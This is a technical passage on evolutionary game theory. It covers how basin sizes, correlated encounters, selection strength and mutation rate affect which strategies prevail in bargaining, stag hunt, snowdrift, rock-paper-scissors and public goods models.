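The long-run share under rare mutation is nevertheless the same in both populations. The advantages on the ring add up to −4.5 + 0.5(N − 3) − 1, or (N − 14)/2, which is also the sum for the population in which everyone meets everyone. Two models can thus have the same stationary distribution even though one needs about 10²⁷ times as many mutants as the other to reach it.

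### Basin size as an explanation

If mutation is too slow to matter, the size of an outcome's basin of attraction might still explain why that outcome is common. Philosophers have debated this using a game in which two players divide a cake. Each demands a share without knowing the other's demand. If the demands add up to no more than the whole cake, both get what they asked for, and otherwise neither gets anything. Laboratory players of this simple game demand half, and Brian Skyrms tried to explain why in his 1996 book *Evolution of the Social Contract*.

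The smallest version of the game has three strategies: modest players demand 1/3, fair players 1/2 and greedy players 2/3. The replicator equation has two stable outcomes, one where everyone is fair and one where half the population is modest and half is greedy. In the mixed state both types earn 1/3 on average, while a fair newcomer gets its demand only against modest players and earns 1/4 on average. A few fair players therefore can't spread, although everyone would earn 1/2 if all were fair.

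Alexander and Skyrms (1999), in *Bargaining with Neighbors*, measured the basins for a version with ten dimes instead of a cake. They ran the replicator dynamics from 100,000 random starts:

| Final state | Number of starts |
|---|---|
| Everyone demands five | 62,209 |
| Some demand four, others six | 27,469 |
| Some demand three, others seven | 8,801 |
| More unequal mixtures | 1,521 |

With coarser or finer divisions of the money, between 57% and 63% of starts led to equal division.

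D'Arms, Batterman and Gorny (1998), in *Game Theoretic Explanations and the Evolution of Justice*, object that a large basin of attraction for fair division gives at best a statistical explanation of it. Fair division is more likely than unequal division only if every initial state is equally probable, and even then there is a substantial chance of unequal division.

In the stag hunt, the basin sizes give stag hunting a 57% chance of winning if every starting share is equally likely. But if 10,000 hunters each toss a fair coin to choose their first strategy, the starting share will be very close to 50%, and stag hunting is practically certain to win under the replicator equation. If each hunter instead chooses stag with probability 0.4, hare hunting is practically certain to win. Basin sizes therefore give probabilities only when combined with an assumption about how populations start, which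 the game doesn't specify.

Mutation doesn't move populations out of unequal mixtures soon enough to save the explanation. Alexander and Skyrms report Young's proof that the share of time spent in fair division approaches one as experiments become rare. They then ask how long a population of 10,000 would need to escape from the mixture of fours and sixes. In that mixture a third of the players demand six, and everyone earns four dimes on average. Demanding five earns more than four only if fewer than 20% of players demand six, so 1,334 of those demanding six would have to try five at the same time.

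### The dispute over correlation

Skyrms addressed the sensitivity to initial frequencies by dropping the assumption that players meet at random. In his model, a player whose strategy has population share x meets another user of that strategy with probability x + e(1 − x) instead of x. With e = 0.2, every initial population that includes some fair players reaches fair division, so the initial frequencies no longer matter, provided there is a reason to expect this correlation.

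D'Arms and colleagues doubt that there is a reason to expect players to meet others with the same strategy. Children who learn strategies from their parents may well meet others who learned the same ones. But Skyrms also wanted the model to cover people who choose strategies deliberately, who won't necessarily seek out others who chose the same one. Fair players gain from meeting each other. Modest players always get their third, so they have no reason to care whom they meet. Greedy players get nothing from each other, so they should avoid one another.

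In a population of modest and greedy players at equilibrium, everyone earns 1/3. Fairness can therefore spread only if a rare fair player earns more than 1/3 when the adjusted probabilities are used as the chance of each encounter.

| Who meets their own kind more or less often | Share of modest players at equilibrium | Earnings of a rare fair player |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (random meetings) | 1/2 | 0.25 |
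| All three types more often, by 0.2 | 5/8 | 0.35 |
| Only fair players more often, by 0.2 | 1/2 | 0.30 |
| Fair players more often and greedy players less often, by 0.2 | 3/8 | 0.25 |

Fairness can invade only if greedy players also tend to meet each other, which is against their own interest. Simulations by D'Arms and colleagues support this. When only fair players sought out their own kind, the basin of attraction of the unequal outcome reappeared, and it grew by roughly 67% when greedy players also avoided each other. Lowering players' payoffs when they searched for suitable partners enlarged it by about another 13%.

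They also ask how often real situations resemble the game, since people seldom divide a windfall by submitting demands to a referee. If the game represents cooperation in general, the players will often know each other and can choose their partners, so random meetings are even less plausible.

Skyrms (2000), in *Stability and Explanatory Significance of Some Simple Evolutionary Models*, argues that an equilibrium that attracts only nearby states supports a "how possible" explanation, while one that attracts every state in which all strategies are present comes close to a "why necessarily" explanation. Without correlation, fair division has only a "how possible" explanation. But a population with more than 70% fair players always ends up entirely fair, because a fair player then earns at least 0.35, a modest one 1/3 and a greedy one at most 0.2. This holds for any dynamics in which the strategy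 with the highest payoff grows.

Skyrms proves that with e = 0.2 for all three strategies, any population that initially includes fair players converges to fair division under any dynamics in which strategies with above-average payoffs grow and the others shrink. The correlated model is also structurally stable, unlike the model with random meetings. In a population of greedy players who meet at random, a fair newcomer earns nothing, just as the greedy players do. Because of this tie, arbitrarily small terms in the equation can determine the direction of change. Correlation breaks the tie because fair players then sometimes meet each other.

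Structural stability protects a result only against small changes, and Skyrms concedes that larger changes in correlation matter. According to the calculation behind the table, the unequal mixture becomes stable again once e falls to 1/6, not far below the 0.2 that he assumed. Skyrms accepts that the explanation needs independent evidence for that much correlation and calls his models only the beginning of the story.

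Skyrms and D'Arms and colleagues still disagree about strong correlation. D'Arms and colleagues report that the unequal mixture's basin of attraction keeps growing when fair and greedy players both become better at choosing partners. Skyrms suspects that this mixture eventually becomes unstable as correlation increases. He must be right in the extreme case where fair players always meet each other, because they would then earn 1/2 each, more than the 1/3 that modest and greedy players earn in equilibrium.

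Fixed neighbourhoods are one way correlation can arise without anyone choosing it. Alexander and Skyrms placed 10,000 players on a square lattice, where each played the ten-dime game with eight neighbours and copied the most successful of them. Fair division took over in more than 99.5% of runs, after about 16 generations on average. In every run where it failed, fewer than 17 players had demanded five at the start.

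To check that the neighbourhoods caused the change, Alexander and Skyrms also drew new neighbours at random in every generation. Fair division then won 6,833 of 10,000 runs, compared with 9,972 when neighbours stayed the same. A patch of fair players grows because players who demand six at its edge earn less than their fair neighbours. A player who demands six there gets nothing from three fair neighbours and at most 30 dimes from the other five. The fair neighbours earn 35, and fair players further inside earn 40, so nobody in the patch has a reason to switch.

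The lattice greatly reduces the influence of initial frequencies and produces the correlation that Skyrms had assumed. But this answers the objection from D'Arms and colleagues only for societies in which people can't choose whom they deal with, because a greedy player on the lattice can't look for modest partners.

### The mix of newcomers

With three or more strategies, the starting share of one strategy is not enough to predict whether it survives. Suppose there are three conventions, and two people who meet each earn 1 if they follow the same convention and 0 otherwise. Under the replicator equation, the difference between the growth rates of two conventions equals the difference between their shares, so the most common convention stays ahead and takes over. An established convention with 40% of the population therefore wins if two newcomers have 30% each, but disappears if one has 50%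 and the other 10%.

Dubey and Chakraborty (2026), in *Stochastic evolutionary dynamics in structured populations*, extend this question to finite populations on random networks in which everyone has the same number of neighbours. Individuals with higher payoffs reproduce more often, and each offspring replaces a random neighbour. For weak selection, Dubey and Chakraborty derive the fixation probability of each of three strategies from any starting mix. Without selection, this probability equals the strategy's starting share, as it does with two strategies.

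They call an established strategy evolutionarily stable against two mutant types if it meets two conditions:

- It has a higher expected payoff than either mutant type.
- Selection lowers each mutant type's chance of taking over to below its starting share.

Both conditions depend on the ratio of the mutant types. For the three conventions, the payoff condition reduces to N > M(1 + g), where M is the number of mutants and g is the larger type's share of them. With N = 100 and M = 60, the condition holds if the mutants divide equally, because the right-hand side is 90, and fails if they divide 50 to 10, because it is 110. The condition on fixation probabilities also holds at 30 to 30, where selection lowers both mutants' chances, and fails at 50 to 10, where selection raises the larger group's chance above 50%. The ratio alone therefore determines whether the established convention counts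 as stable, and in this game that is true for any number of neighbours above two. In less symmetric games, stability can also depend on critical values of the mean degree.

Because all three conventions have the same payoff here, the ratio between the two new ones matters only if mutants make up more than half of the population. This threshold is lower if one new convention has a higher payoff. If its payoff is 3 instead of 1, the ratio can matter under the replicator equation with only 30 mutants in a population of 100. The mutants displace the established convention if 25 of them follow the better convention and 5 follow the other, but they die out if 15 follow each.

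## Selection strength

In the stag hunt, selection strength β determines how far the leading strategy is ahead, but not which strategy leads. This has been proved for two strategies under many copying rules. It does not hold with a third strategy, and the ranking can then reverse at values of β that look negligible. Whether a value is negligible depends on the payoff units and population size.

### The unit of β

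In the pairwise comparison rule, β appears only in a product with the payoff advantage. If the role model earns 2 more and β is 0.1, the product is 0.2 and the focal individual copies with probability 0.55. Multiplying every payoff by ten raises the product to 2 and the probability to 0.88, the same as keeping the payoffs and raising β to 1. β is therefore measured per unit of payoff, and a modeller who switches from euros to cents has to divide it by 100 to keep the same model.

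Readers can interpret a tested range of β only if they know the payoffs. Suppose two studies both vary β from 0.01 to 1. In one, payoffs typically differ by 1, so the probability of copying the better strategy runs from just over 50% to 73%. In the other, they differ by 100, and the probability runs from 73% to practically 100%, so the two ranges share only an endpoint. It would help if authors reported β multiplied by a typical payoff difference.

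Adding the same amount to every payoff has no effect under pairwise comparison, which depends only on payoff differences, but it can matter under other rules. In a Moran process with fitness 1 + β × payoff and β = 1, payoffs of 3 and 1 give one individual twice the fitness of the other. Adding 100 to both payoffs reduces that advantage to 2%. McAvoy, Rao and Hauert (2021), in *Intriguing effects of selection intensity on the evolution of prosocial behaviors*, ask which functions from payoff to reproductive rate avoid this effect. They require that the rate is never negative, never falls as payoff rises and has no jumps, that β multiplies payoffs, and that adding the same amount to every payoff leaves the competition unchanged. Only the exponential function meets all five requirements.

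### Why β cannot change the ranking of two strategies

As Antal and colleagues proved, the ranking of two strategies depends only on the payoffs and N, whatever β and μ are. Earlier proofs had needed either rare mutation or weak selection. The argument rests on comparing each state with its mirror image, in which the numbers of A and B players are swapped. In a two-player game, A's payoff advantage Δ(j) changes by the same amount with each additional A player, so the sum Δ(j) + Δ(N − j) is the same for every j. Working it out gives

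Δ(j) + Δ(N − j) = (a(N − 2) + bN − cN − d(N − 2))/(N − 1).

A is more common than B in the long run exactly when this sum is positive. In the stag hunt with N = 20, it is 6/19, or about 0.3. In every state, stag hunters do slightly better relative to hare hunters than hare hunters do relative to stag hunters when their numbers are swapped. For example, stag hunters earn 1.7 less than hare hunters when only five individuals hunt stag, whereas hare hunters earn 2.0 less than stag hunters when only five hunt hare.

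The step from j to j + 1 A players is therefore more likely than the corresponding step in B's favour, from N − j to N − j − 1. Multiplying these comparisons together shows that the population spends more time with N − j A players than with j when j < N/2. A larger β or a smaller μ changes the size of this difference but not its sign.

Antal and colleagues name two requirements, and their model contains three further assumptions:

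- Payoffs from separate encounters add up, so that Δ(j) is a straight line in j.
- The strategies affect the process only through the payoff difference.
- Mutation from A to B is as likely as from B to A.
- Everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else.
- At most one individual changes strategy per step.

The second requirement rules out the Moran process with linear fitness, except under weak selection. Fitness in this process is 1 − w + w × payoff, where w runs from 0 to 1 and sets the selection strength, as β does. With 20 hunters and rare mutation, stag hunting is the more common strategy in the long run only when w is below about 0.05. Its long-run share is 7% at w = 0.5 and zero at w = 1, where fitness equals payoff. The payoff table and population size stay the same, so selection strength alone reverses the ranking.

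### What weak selection leaves out

Many formulas in this field assume weak selection, because the fixation probability then reduces to 1/N plus a correction proportional to β. For a single stag hunter, the correction is −β(N + 7)/(3N), which is −0.45β at N = 20. The table compares this approximation with the exact value and with an approximation that also includes the β² term.

| β | Exact | First order | Second order |
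|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0456 | 0.0455 | 0.0456 |
| 0.05 | 0.0308 | 0.0275 | 0.0306 |
| 0.1 | 0.0178 | 0.0050 | 0.0176 |
| 0.2 | 0.0053 | −0.0400 | 0.0104 |

At β = 0.2 the first-order formula gives a negative probability, even though a hunter who sees someone earning 1 more still copies that person only 55% of the time. The approximation needs βN to be small, not just β. (How large N may become as β shrinks is a question about population size.)

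Within its range, the approximation applies to many copying rules once β is rescaled. *Universality of weak selection* (Wu, Altrock and colleagues, 2010) considers any rule in which the chance of copying, g, is a smooth, non-decreasing function of β times the payoff advantage. If g is positive and rising at zero, the terms in β and β² depend on the rule only through 2g′(0)/g(0), where g′(0) is the slope at zero, and this number can be absorbed into β. It is 1 for the pairwise comparison rule used here and 2.26 for a similar S-shaped rule based on the error function, g(x) = (1 + erf(x))/2, so a β of 0.1 under the error-function rule has the same effect as 0.226 under the pairwise comparison rule. Moran processes also agree to first order, but their second-order term depends on the curvature of the fitness function as well.

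One consequence is the one-third rule. In a large population of N players in a coordination game, weak selection raises a single mutant's chance of taking over above 1/N if the mutant strategy's frequency at the unstable equilibrium is below one third. In the stag hunt this frequency is 3/7, so weak selection lowers the chance below 1/N (see table).

The universality has several exceptions:

- If g has zero slope at zero, both terms vanish. Wu, Altrock and colleagues give the example of a rule that responds to the cube of the payoff difference, under which the one-third rule generally fails.
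- If individuals copy only those who earn more, the process never moves against selection, however small β is. It has no weak-selection limit.
- The average time a successful mutant needs to take over depends on the game in the same way under all these rules to first order in β, but not to second order.
- On networks, rules that are equivalent in an unstructured population can favour different strategies even under weak selection.

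Universality is a kind of structural robustness because it concerns changes in the copying rule. It holds only while β is small, so it is not evidence that a ranking stays the same as β grows.

### Games with more than two players

In *Extrapolating Weak Selection in Evolutionary Games*, Wu, García and colleagues (2013) studied how often the ranking of strategies under weak selection no longer holds at higher β, assuming rare mutation and an unstructured population. For two strategies, this depends on the number of players in each game and on the copying rule.

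Under pairwise comparison with rare mutation, the ranking depends only on whether A's payoff advantages Δ in the mixed states sum to more than zero, so the selection strength β doesn't affect it. This holds for any number of players per game. But under the error-function rule at large β, each mixed state contributes a factor to ρ_A/ρ_B that scales roughly as exp(β²Δ²) where A is ahead and exp(−β²Δ²) where B is ahead. The ranking under strong selection therefore depends on the sum of the squared advantages, with B's counted as negative.

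Suppose A earns 1 more than B in ten of the mixed states and 3 less in three of them. The plain sum is 10 − 9 = 1, so A leads under weak selection. The sum of the squares, with each difference keeping its sign, is 10 − 27 = −17, so B leads under strong selection. The advantages can't be distributed like this in a two-player game, because A does better in each state than B does in its mirror image. They can with three or more players, because A's advantage need not change linearly with the number of A players. Wu, García and colleagues give a three-player game in a population of 100 whose ranking reverses under the error-function rule but not under pairwise comparison, although the two rules look almost identical when graphed.

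### A reversal with three strategies

The ranking of strategies can also change in two-player games with three strategies under the ordinary pairwise comparison rule. Wang and Durrett (2018), in a paper also called *Extrapolating Weak Selection in Evolutionary Games*, analyze a version of rock-paper-scissors with unequal prizes. Each row shows what a strategy earns against each of the three strategies.

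| | Against rock | Against scissors | Against paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Rock** | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| **Scissors** | −3 | 0 | 2 |
| **Paper** | 4 | −1 | 0 |

Under weak selection, the strategies rank from most to least common by what each earns in total against the others minus what the others earn against it. This difference is 3 − 0 = 3 for paper, −1 − 0 = −1 for scissors and −1 − 1 = −2 for rock, so paper is the most common strategy and rock the least common.

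When βN is large, a mutant practically never takes over unless it beats the strategy already in place. Only paper can then replace rock, only rock can replace scissors, and only scissors can replace paper. If β is small, the mutant's chance of success is proportional to its initial payoff advantage, which is 4 for paper entering a population of rock, 1 for rock entering scissors, and 2 for scissors entering paper. A population of scissors therefore lasts on average four times as long as one of rock and twice as long as one of paper, so the population spends 4/7 of the time as scissors, 2/7 as paper and 1/7 as rock.

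Scissors leads not because it earns much, but because the strategy that beats it does so by a small margin. Wang and Durrett's formulas for large populations give the values in between:

| βN | Rock | Scissors | Paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 1 | 21% | 38% | 41% |
| 2 | 18% | 43% | 39% |
| 10 | 16% | 53% | 31% |
| Very large, with β still small | 14% | 57% | 29% |

Scissors overtakes paper between βN = 1 and βN = 2. In a population of 1,000, this happens at a β below 0.002. Even at β = 0.002, an individual copies someone who earns 4 more with a probability of only 50.2%. The weak-selection ranking is therefore already wrong at a selection strength that would count as weak in almost any description of individual behaviour.

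Once β itself is large, any mutant that beats the established strategy is practically certain to take over, and the three shares return to one third each. Testing only a tiny β and a huge one would therefore show three equally common strategies both times and miss that scissors leads in between. This is an instance of a theorem by Wu, García and colleagues. For any smooth, strictly increasing copying rule, any chosen positive β and a large enough population, some three-strategy game has equal shares at both extremes and a change of ranking at the chosen β.

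### How common reversals are

To estimate how often this happens, Wu, García and colleagues generated random games, drawing each payoff independently from either a uniform distribution between 0 and 1 or a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. For each game, they calculated the strategies' long-run shares under pairwise comparison, from β = 0 up to the highest value the computer's arithmetic allowed, and counted how often two strategies swapped ranks.

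| Number of strategies | Result |
|---|---|
| 2 | No changes, by the theorem |
| 3 | At least one change in more than a quarter of games |
| 4 | At least one change in more than half |
| 5 | More than one change per game on average |
| 8 | At least one change in almost every game |

The two payoff distributions gave similar results. Part of the increase occurs because more strategies form more pairs that can change places, with 28 pairs among eight strategies and three among three. A change between the sixth and seventh places also counts, although it wouldn't matter to a study that reports only the most common strategy. The percentages show how little the mathematics guarantees, but they are a poor guide to the risk in any particular published model, because researchers don't choose their games at random.

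In some published models, the most common strategy changes with selection strength. One example is a public goods game in which groups of five, drawn from a population of 100, can each contribute 1 to a common pool. The pool triples and is split equally among the group. Cooperators contribute, defectors don't, and punishers contribute and also give up 0.3 to impose a fine of 1 on defectors. Punishers are the most common type under weak selection, but defectors are the most common at moderate β, whether fitness is an exponential or a linear function of payoff.

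The reason is similar to that in rock-paper-scissors. Without defectors, cooperators and punishers earn the same, so cooperators can replace punishers by chance. Defectors then easily replace cooperators. A lone punisher among defectors loses payoff by contributing and punishing, so it is less likely to take over when selection is stronger. Wu, García and colleagues describe the general pattern in terms of risk dominance. Under strong selection, the population moves between each pair of strategies towards the risk-dominant one, while under weak selection, the outcome depends on the sum of the comparisons between all pairs. A paper that uses a weak-selection formula to show that punishment wins has shown this only for weak selection.

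### Weak and strong selection on networks

β also changes how much network structure affects the outcome. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), in *Evolutionary game theory*, compare the stag hunt with the snowdrift game. In the snowdrift game, two drivers are stuck at either end of a blocked road, and each would rather let the other shovel but does best to shovel if the other won't. In an unstructured population, this game leads to a stable mixture of cooperators, who shovel, and defectors, who don't.

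Under weak selection, a large random network in which everyone has k neighbours has the same effect as a change in the payoff table. Roca and colleagues attribute this result to Ohtsuki and Nowak. For pairwise comparison, the change adds (a + b − c − d)/(k − 2) to b and subtracts the same amount from c. In the stag hunt a + b − c − d equals 1, so with four neighbours b rises from 0 to 0.5 and c falls from 6 to 5.5. The share of stag hunters needed for stag hunting to spread then drops from 43% to 36%.

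A snowdrift game with a = 10, b = 6, c = 12 and d = 3, where A means cooperating, also has a + b − c − d = 1, so the network changes b and c by the same half point. This raises the stable share of cooperators from 60% to 70%. Weak selection on the network thus helps cooperation in both games.

Under strong selection, a lattice generally affects stag hunts and snowdrift games differently. Roca and colleagues simulated lattices where two neighbours often have other neighbours in common, and found that cooperation became more common in stag hunts and less common in most snowdrift games. Individuals in these simulations copied only neighbours with higher payoffs, with a probability proportional to the payoff difference. Cooperators form clusters, and the outcome depends on what happens at the edges of those clusters. A high local share of cooperators makes cooperating more attractive in a stag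 hunt but less attractive in a snowdrift game. A modeller who used the weak-selection formula to calculate the lattice's effect on snowdrift games could get even the direction wrong.

Roca and colleagues then used the pairwise comparison rule and lowered the selection strength β from 10 to 1, 0.1 and 0.01, with payoffs of 1 for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection. At β = 10, the lattice results resembled those under the first rule. As β fell, the lattice made less difference, and its effects on the two games became more alike. The same happened on networks with a few highly connected hubs. They conclude that the weak and strong selection limits are not comparable. A finding that the network hardly matters may therefore only mean that β was small, and a strong network effect should be reported with the β at which it occurred.

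Intermediate values of β can again produce outcomes that could not be predicted from either limit. No network is known on which weak selection favours cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma if individuals first compete across the whole population to reproduce and the offspring then replaces a random neighbour. Under this rule, cooperators compete with the neighbours they help. McAvoy, Rao and Hauert found that cooperation can nevertheless evolve if selection is weak enough for a rare cooperator to gain a foothold by chance, but strong enough for cooperation to spread from there. They describe the effect of β on the long-run outcome as highly non-monotonic, so a one-at-a-time test with two or three values of β could easily miss it.

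### Repeated games

Nowak (2026), in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas*, found that average payoff stayed high over a broad range of β in simulated populations of 1,000 individuals with a mutation rate of 0.01. Only very strong selection reduced it, as happened in some games at β = 1,000. Pairs played the same game repeatedly and could react to the last one or two rounds. The games included prisoner's dilemmas, stag hunts, snowdrift games and harmony games (where cooperating always gives the higher payoff). The study measured average payoff on a scale from the lowest to the highest that a pair could achieve.

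Payoffs in this test are 1 for mutual cooperation, 0 for mutual defection, and between −8 and 9 when one player cooperates and the other defects. A β of 1,000 therefore makes copying almost deterministic, even when payoffs differ by only 0.01. Nowak's explanation is that a population needs some chance events to escape long periods of defection.

The lower end of the range is less safe than this test suggests. Nowak also studied a harder game in which cooperating costs 0.95 and gives the partner 1. The average payoff was low for β up to about 1, reached about 97% of the maximum between roughly 100 and 1,000, and collapsed at higher values. In this game, two players who always cooperate earn only 0.05 more per round than two who always defect, so someone comparing these payoffs would choose the cooperator's strategy with a probability of 51% at β = 1 and 99% at β = 100.

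Strong selection makes both cooperation and defection harder to displace, and the balance between them depends on population size. With 100 individuals and β = 10,000, the population was in a cooperative state at most about 15% of the time at any mutation rate. With 1,000 individuals, it still reached almost complete cooperation, but only in a narrow band of mutation rates. Raising the cost of cooperating to 0.99 narrowed the range of β that supported cooperation and shifted it upwards. This fits the payoff scale, because mutual cooperation at that cost gains only 0.01 over mutual defection, so β has to be five times as large to give the same probability of copying.

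## Mutation rate

Under the conditions listed for selection strength, changing the mutation rate μ cannot change which of two strategies leads. With three or more strategies, the leading strategy can change at μ as low as 0.01 in a population of 100. The outcome also depends on which strategies mutants adopt, and a study that varies only μ does not test this.

### From uniform populations to equal shares

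At low rates, mutation mainly supplies newcomers. The population is uniform most of the time, and now and then a mutant takes over. At high rates, so many individuals choose at random that payoffs hardly matter, and every strategy approaches an equal share. The formula for the stationary distribution shows the transition in the stag hunt with N = 20 and β = 0.1:

| Mutation rate μ | Time in uniform populations | Average share of stag hunters |
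|---|---|---|
| Rare-mutation limit | 100% | 57.4% |
| 0.001 | 96% | 57.3% |
| 0.01 | 69% | 56.3% |
| 0.1 | 4% | 51.9% |
| 1 | 0.0002% | 50% |

Stag hunters lead at every mutation rate below 1, but at μ = 0.1 they have lost most of their lead. At μ = 0.01 the population is mixed almost a third of the time, yet their average share is only about one percentage point below its limit. For most of that mixed time, only one or two hunters differ from the rest.

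The effect of mutation depends more on Nμ, the average number of mutations in N steps, than on μ alone. For weak selection and large populations, *Mutation-selection equilibrium in games with multiple strategies* gives formulas for the average share of each strategy in the Moran process. With two strategies, they imply that mutation multiplies the leading strategy's lead by (1 − μ)/(1 + Nμ). A mutation rate of 0.01 cuts the lead by about half in a population of 100 and by about 90% in a population of 1,000.

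### How rare is rare enough

The bounds on μ from *How small are small mutation rates?* differ enormously between coexistence games and all other games. In a coexistence game, the best reply to either strategy is the other one. The table gives both bounds for a population of 100. The last column applies if each individual reconsiders its strategy once a day on average.

| Type of game | Bound on μ | Value at N = 100 | Time between mutations |
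|---|---|---|---|
| Coexistence | Necessary: μ < e^(−N)/√N | 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁵ | 7 × 10³⁹ years |
| All others | Sufficient: μ < 1/(N ln N) | 0.0022 | 4.6 days |

No real population meets the bound for coexistence games, because a mutant neither takes over nor dies out within a reasonable time. It spreads until the population reaches the stable mixture and then remains there.

Using the rare-mutation limit anyway can give a badly wrong answer. Take the snowdrift game from the discussion of networks, with a = 10, b = 6, c = 12 and d = 3, in an unstructured population of 100 with β = 1. The payoff advantages of cooperators add up to 43 over the mixed states, so in the limit the population is all cooperators practically all the time. At μ = 0.001, however, it stays close to the stable mixture, with about 59% cooperators. Both calculations put cooperators ahead, but the limit gives practically no defectors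 instead of about 41.

With more than two strategies, this problem arises if any pair can coexist. A modeller should therefore either check every pair before using the limit or simulate the process at the mutation rate of interest.

### Two conditions that can disagree

Under weak selection, the ranking of any number of strategies in a large population depends on two quantities per strategy. Let n be the number of strategies and a_ki the payoff of strategy k against strategy i. *Mutation-selection equilibrium in games with multiple strategies* defines

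L_k = (1/n) × the sum over i of (a_kk + a_ki − a_ik − a_ii),

H_k = (1/n²) × the sum over i and j of (a_kj − a_ij).

At low mutation rates, strategy k has an average share above 1/n if L_k is positive. At high rates, the condition is H_k > 0. At intermediate rates, it is L_k + NμH_k > 0, and the strategy with the largest value of this expression is the most common.

L_k adds up k's contests with each other strategy, because under rare mutation a new mutant usually meets only one established strategy. Each term gives the two-strategy condition for a large population. H_k measures the difference between k's average payoff in an even mixture of all strategies and the average payoff of the whole mixture, because frequent mutation keeps the strategies close to equal shares. When nearly everyone chooses at random, the condition on H_k applies at any selection strength.

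The two can favour different strategies. In the following game, cooperators and defectors play a prisoner's dilemma, while loners stay out and earn nothing.

| | Against cooperator | Against defector | Against loner | L | H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperator** | 10 | 1 | 0 | 8/3 | 1 |
| **Defector** | 11 | 2 | 0 | 4/3 | 5/3 |
| **Loner** | 0 | 0 | 0 | −4 | −8/3 |

Defectors earn 1 more than cooperators do, whether the opponent cooperates or defects, and without loners they would lead at every mutation rate. With loners, cooperators lead when mutation is rare. They replace loners much more easily than defectors do, since two cooperators earn 10 each and two defectors only 2, and this outweighs their disadvantage against defectors. Frequent mutation keeps the three strategies about equally common. Cooperators then earn 11/3 on average and defectors 13/3, so defectors lead.

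In the Moran process, where every step without a mutation produces a copy, the values of L + NμH are equal at Nμ = 2, or a mutation rate of 0.02 in a population of 100. Under the pairwise comparison step used for the stag hunt, an individual copies only about half the time when selection is weak. The same μ then has twice the effect, so the ranking changes at 0.01. Like values of β, mutation rates are therefore not directly comparable between papers with different update rules.

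The defectors' lead after the reversal is also small. According to the formula for the average shares, it is largest near Nμ = 5.5, where it is about a fourteenth of the cooperators' lead under rare mutation. At high mutation rates, all three strategies have shares so close to one third that the change in the most common strategy would be hard to detect.

With a different payoff table, the least common strategy becomes the most common over a narrow range of mutation rates. Strategy 1 earns 1, 0 and 13 against strategies 1, 2 and 3. Strategy 2 earns 0, 4.6 and 8, and strategy 3 earns 0, 7 and 9. Strategy 3 is the least common when Nμ is below 0.53 and the most common when it is above 1.5. For N = 100, that is an increase in μ from about 0.005 to 0.015. Simulations with 30 individuals agreed closely with the predicted shares. Classical game theory does not predict this change, because eliminating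 dominated strategies one after another leaves only strategy 1.

### When exploration changes the winner

Low mutation rates are a better assumption for genetic evolution than for human behavior, because people often try out different strategies. Traulsen, Hauert and colleagues (2009) studied mutation rates up to 1 in public goods games with strong selection in *Exploration dynamics in evolutionary games*. Under strong selection, individuals always copy a role model who earns more and never one who earns less. They used the game with punishers described under selection strength, with the same payoffs and population size of 100.

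With only cooperators and defectors, defectors were more common at every mutation rate below 1. Adding punishers made no difference when mutation was rare, because cooperators replaced punishers by chance and defectors then replaced cooperators. But at high mutation rates, adding punishers made cooperators the most common type.

The payoffs in an even mixture explain why. A cooperator earns 1.2 on average, a punisher 0.8 and a defector 0.27, because defectors are fined, punishers pay to fine them, and cooperators benefit without paying. A defector saves 0.4 by not contributing, since 0.6 of each contribution comes back to the contributor, but loses 1 for every punisher among the other four members of the group. Defecting therefore earns less than cooperating once punishers exceed 10% of the population. Mutation alone keeps each of the three types at an average of at least μ/3, which reaches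 10% at μ = 0.3.

At mutation rates around 0.2, Traulsen and colleagues found two stable states, one dominated by cooperators and one by defectors, and the population moved between them by chance. At 0.5, only a state with mostly cooperators remained. A sweep that stopped at 0.01 would have shown defectors as the most common strategy throughout.

When individuals can also abstain for a fixed income, as "loners", punishers dominate at low mutation rates. Loners displace defectors, and cooperators or punishers then displace loners. In the rare-mutation limit, a population of N individuals consists only of punishers for a fraction (N + 2)/(N + 8) of the time, or 94% for N = 100. At high mutation rates, cooperators are again the most common. The option to abstain therefore determines whether people cooperate when mutation is rare, but has little effect when it is frequent.

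It is less clear whether such high rates are realistic. Traulsen and colleagues point out that about 20% of players contribute in compulsory public goods experiments without punishment, although defecting always pays more. In their model, random exploration alone would produce that many contributors only if μ were about 0.35. But some players surely contribute for other reasons, such as a sense of obligation, so the 20% figure supports a high exploration rate only if one assumes that contributing is a random choice.

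### Reversals with two strategies on networks

The theorem guaranteeing that the ranking of two strategies does not change assumes that everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else. McAvoy and Wakeley (2022), in *Evaluating the structure-coefficient theorem of evolutionary game theory*, calculated each strategy's average share under weak selection for populations with any fixed structure. They compared producers of a social good with non-producers. One kind of producer pays a cost c for each neighbour and gives each a benefit b. The other pays c once, and its neighbours share a single benefit b.

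On a network of 50 individuals with a few highly connected hubs, selection favoured producers of the divided good at low mutation rates even though the benefit was 0.9 and the cost 1. A producer at a hub receives contributions from many neighbours but bears the cost only once, so its strategy spreads to those neighbours, who then support the hub. Frequent mutation disrupts this process because neighbours that copy the hub's strategy do not keep it. As the mutation rate μ increased, the producers' advantage shrank to zero and then became slightly negative.

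On a more even random network with b = 5 and c = 1, selection favoured both kinds of producer at low mutation rates. Producers who bore a separate cost for each neighbour gained more when mutation was very rare, and producers of the divided good gained more at slightly higher rates. These calculations matched McAvoy and Wakeley's simulations better at a selection strength of 0.01 than at 0.05, as expected of a weak-selection approximation. So even with two strategies, a conclusion drawn in the rare-mutation limit can fail at a somewhat higher mutation rate. These examples come from two networks of 50 individuals each, so they don't show how common such reversals are.

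### Which mutants appear

All the results so far assume that a mutant is equally likely to adopt any strategy. Without this assumption, the stag hunt's ranking can reverse even when mutation is extremely rare. Under García and Traulsen's rule for unequal mutation rates, hare hunting overtakes stag hunting once stag hunters mutate more than exp(β(N − 14)/2) times as often as hare hunters. For β = 0.1, this threshold rises from 1.35 in a population of 20 to 74 in a population of 100.

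A bias of 1.35 to 1 is too small to rule out in a real population, whereas a bias of 74 to 1 would need a special explanation. At N = 100 and β = 1, the required ratio is about 5 × 10¹⁸. The ranking is therefore robust to biased mutation in large populations under strong selection, but these populations also take the longest to leave their initial state.

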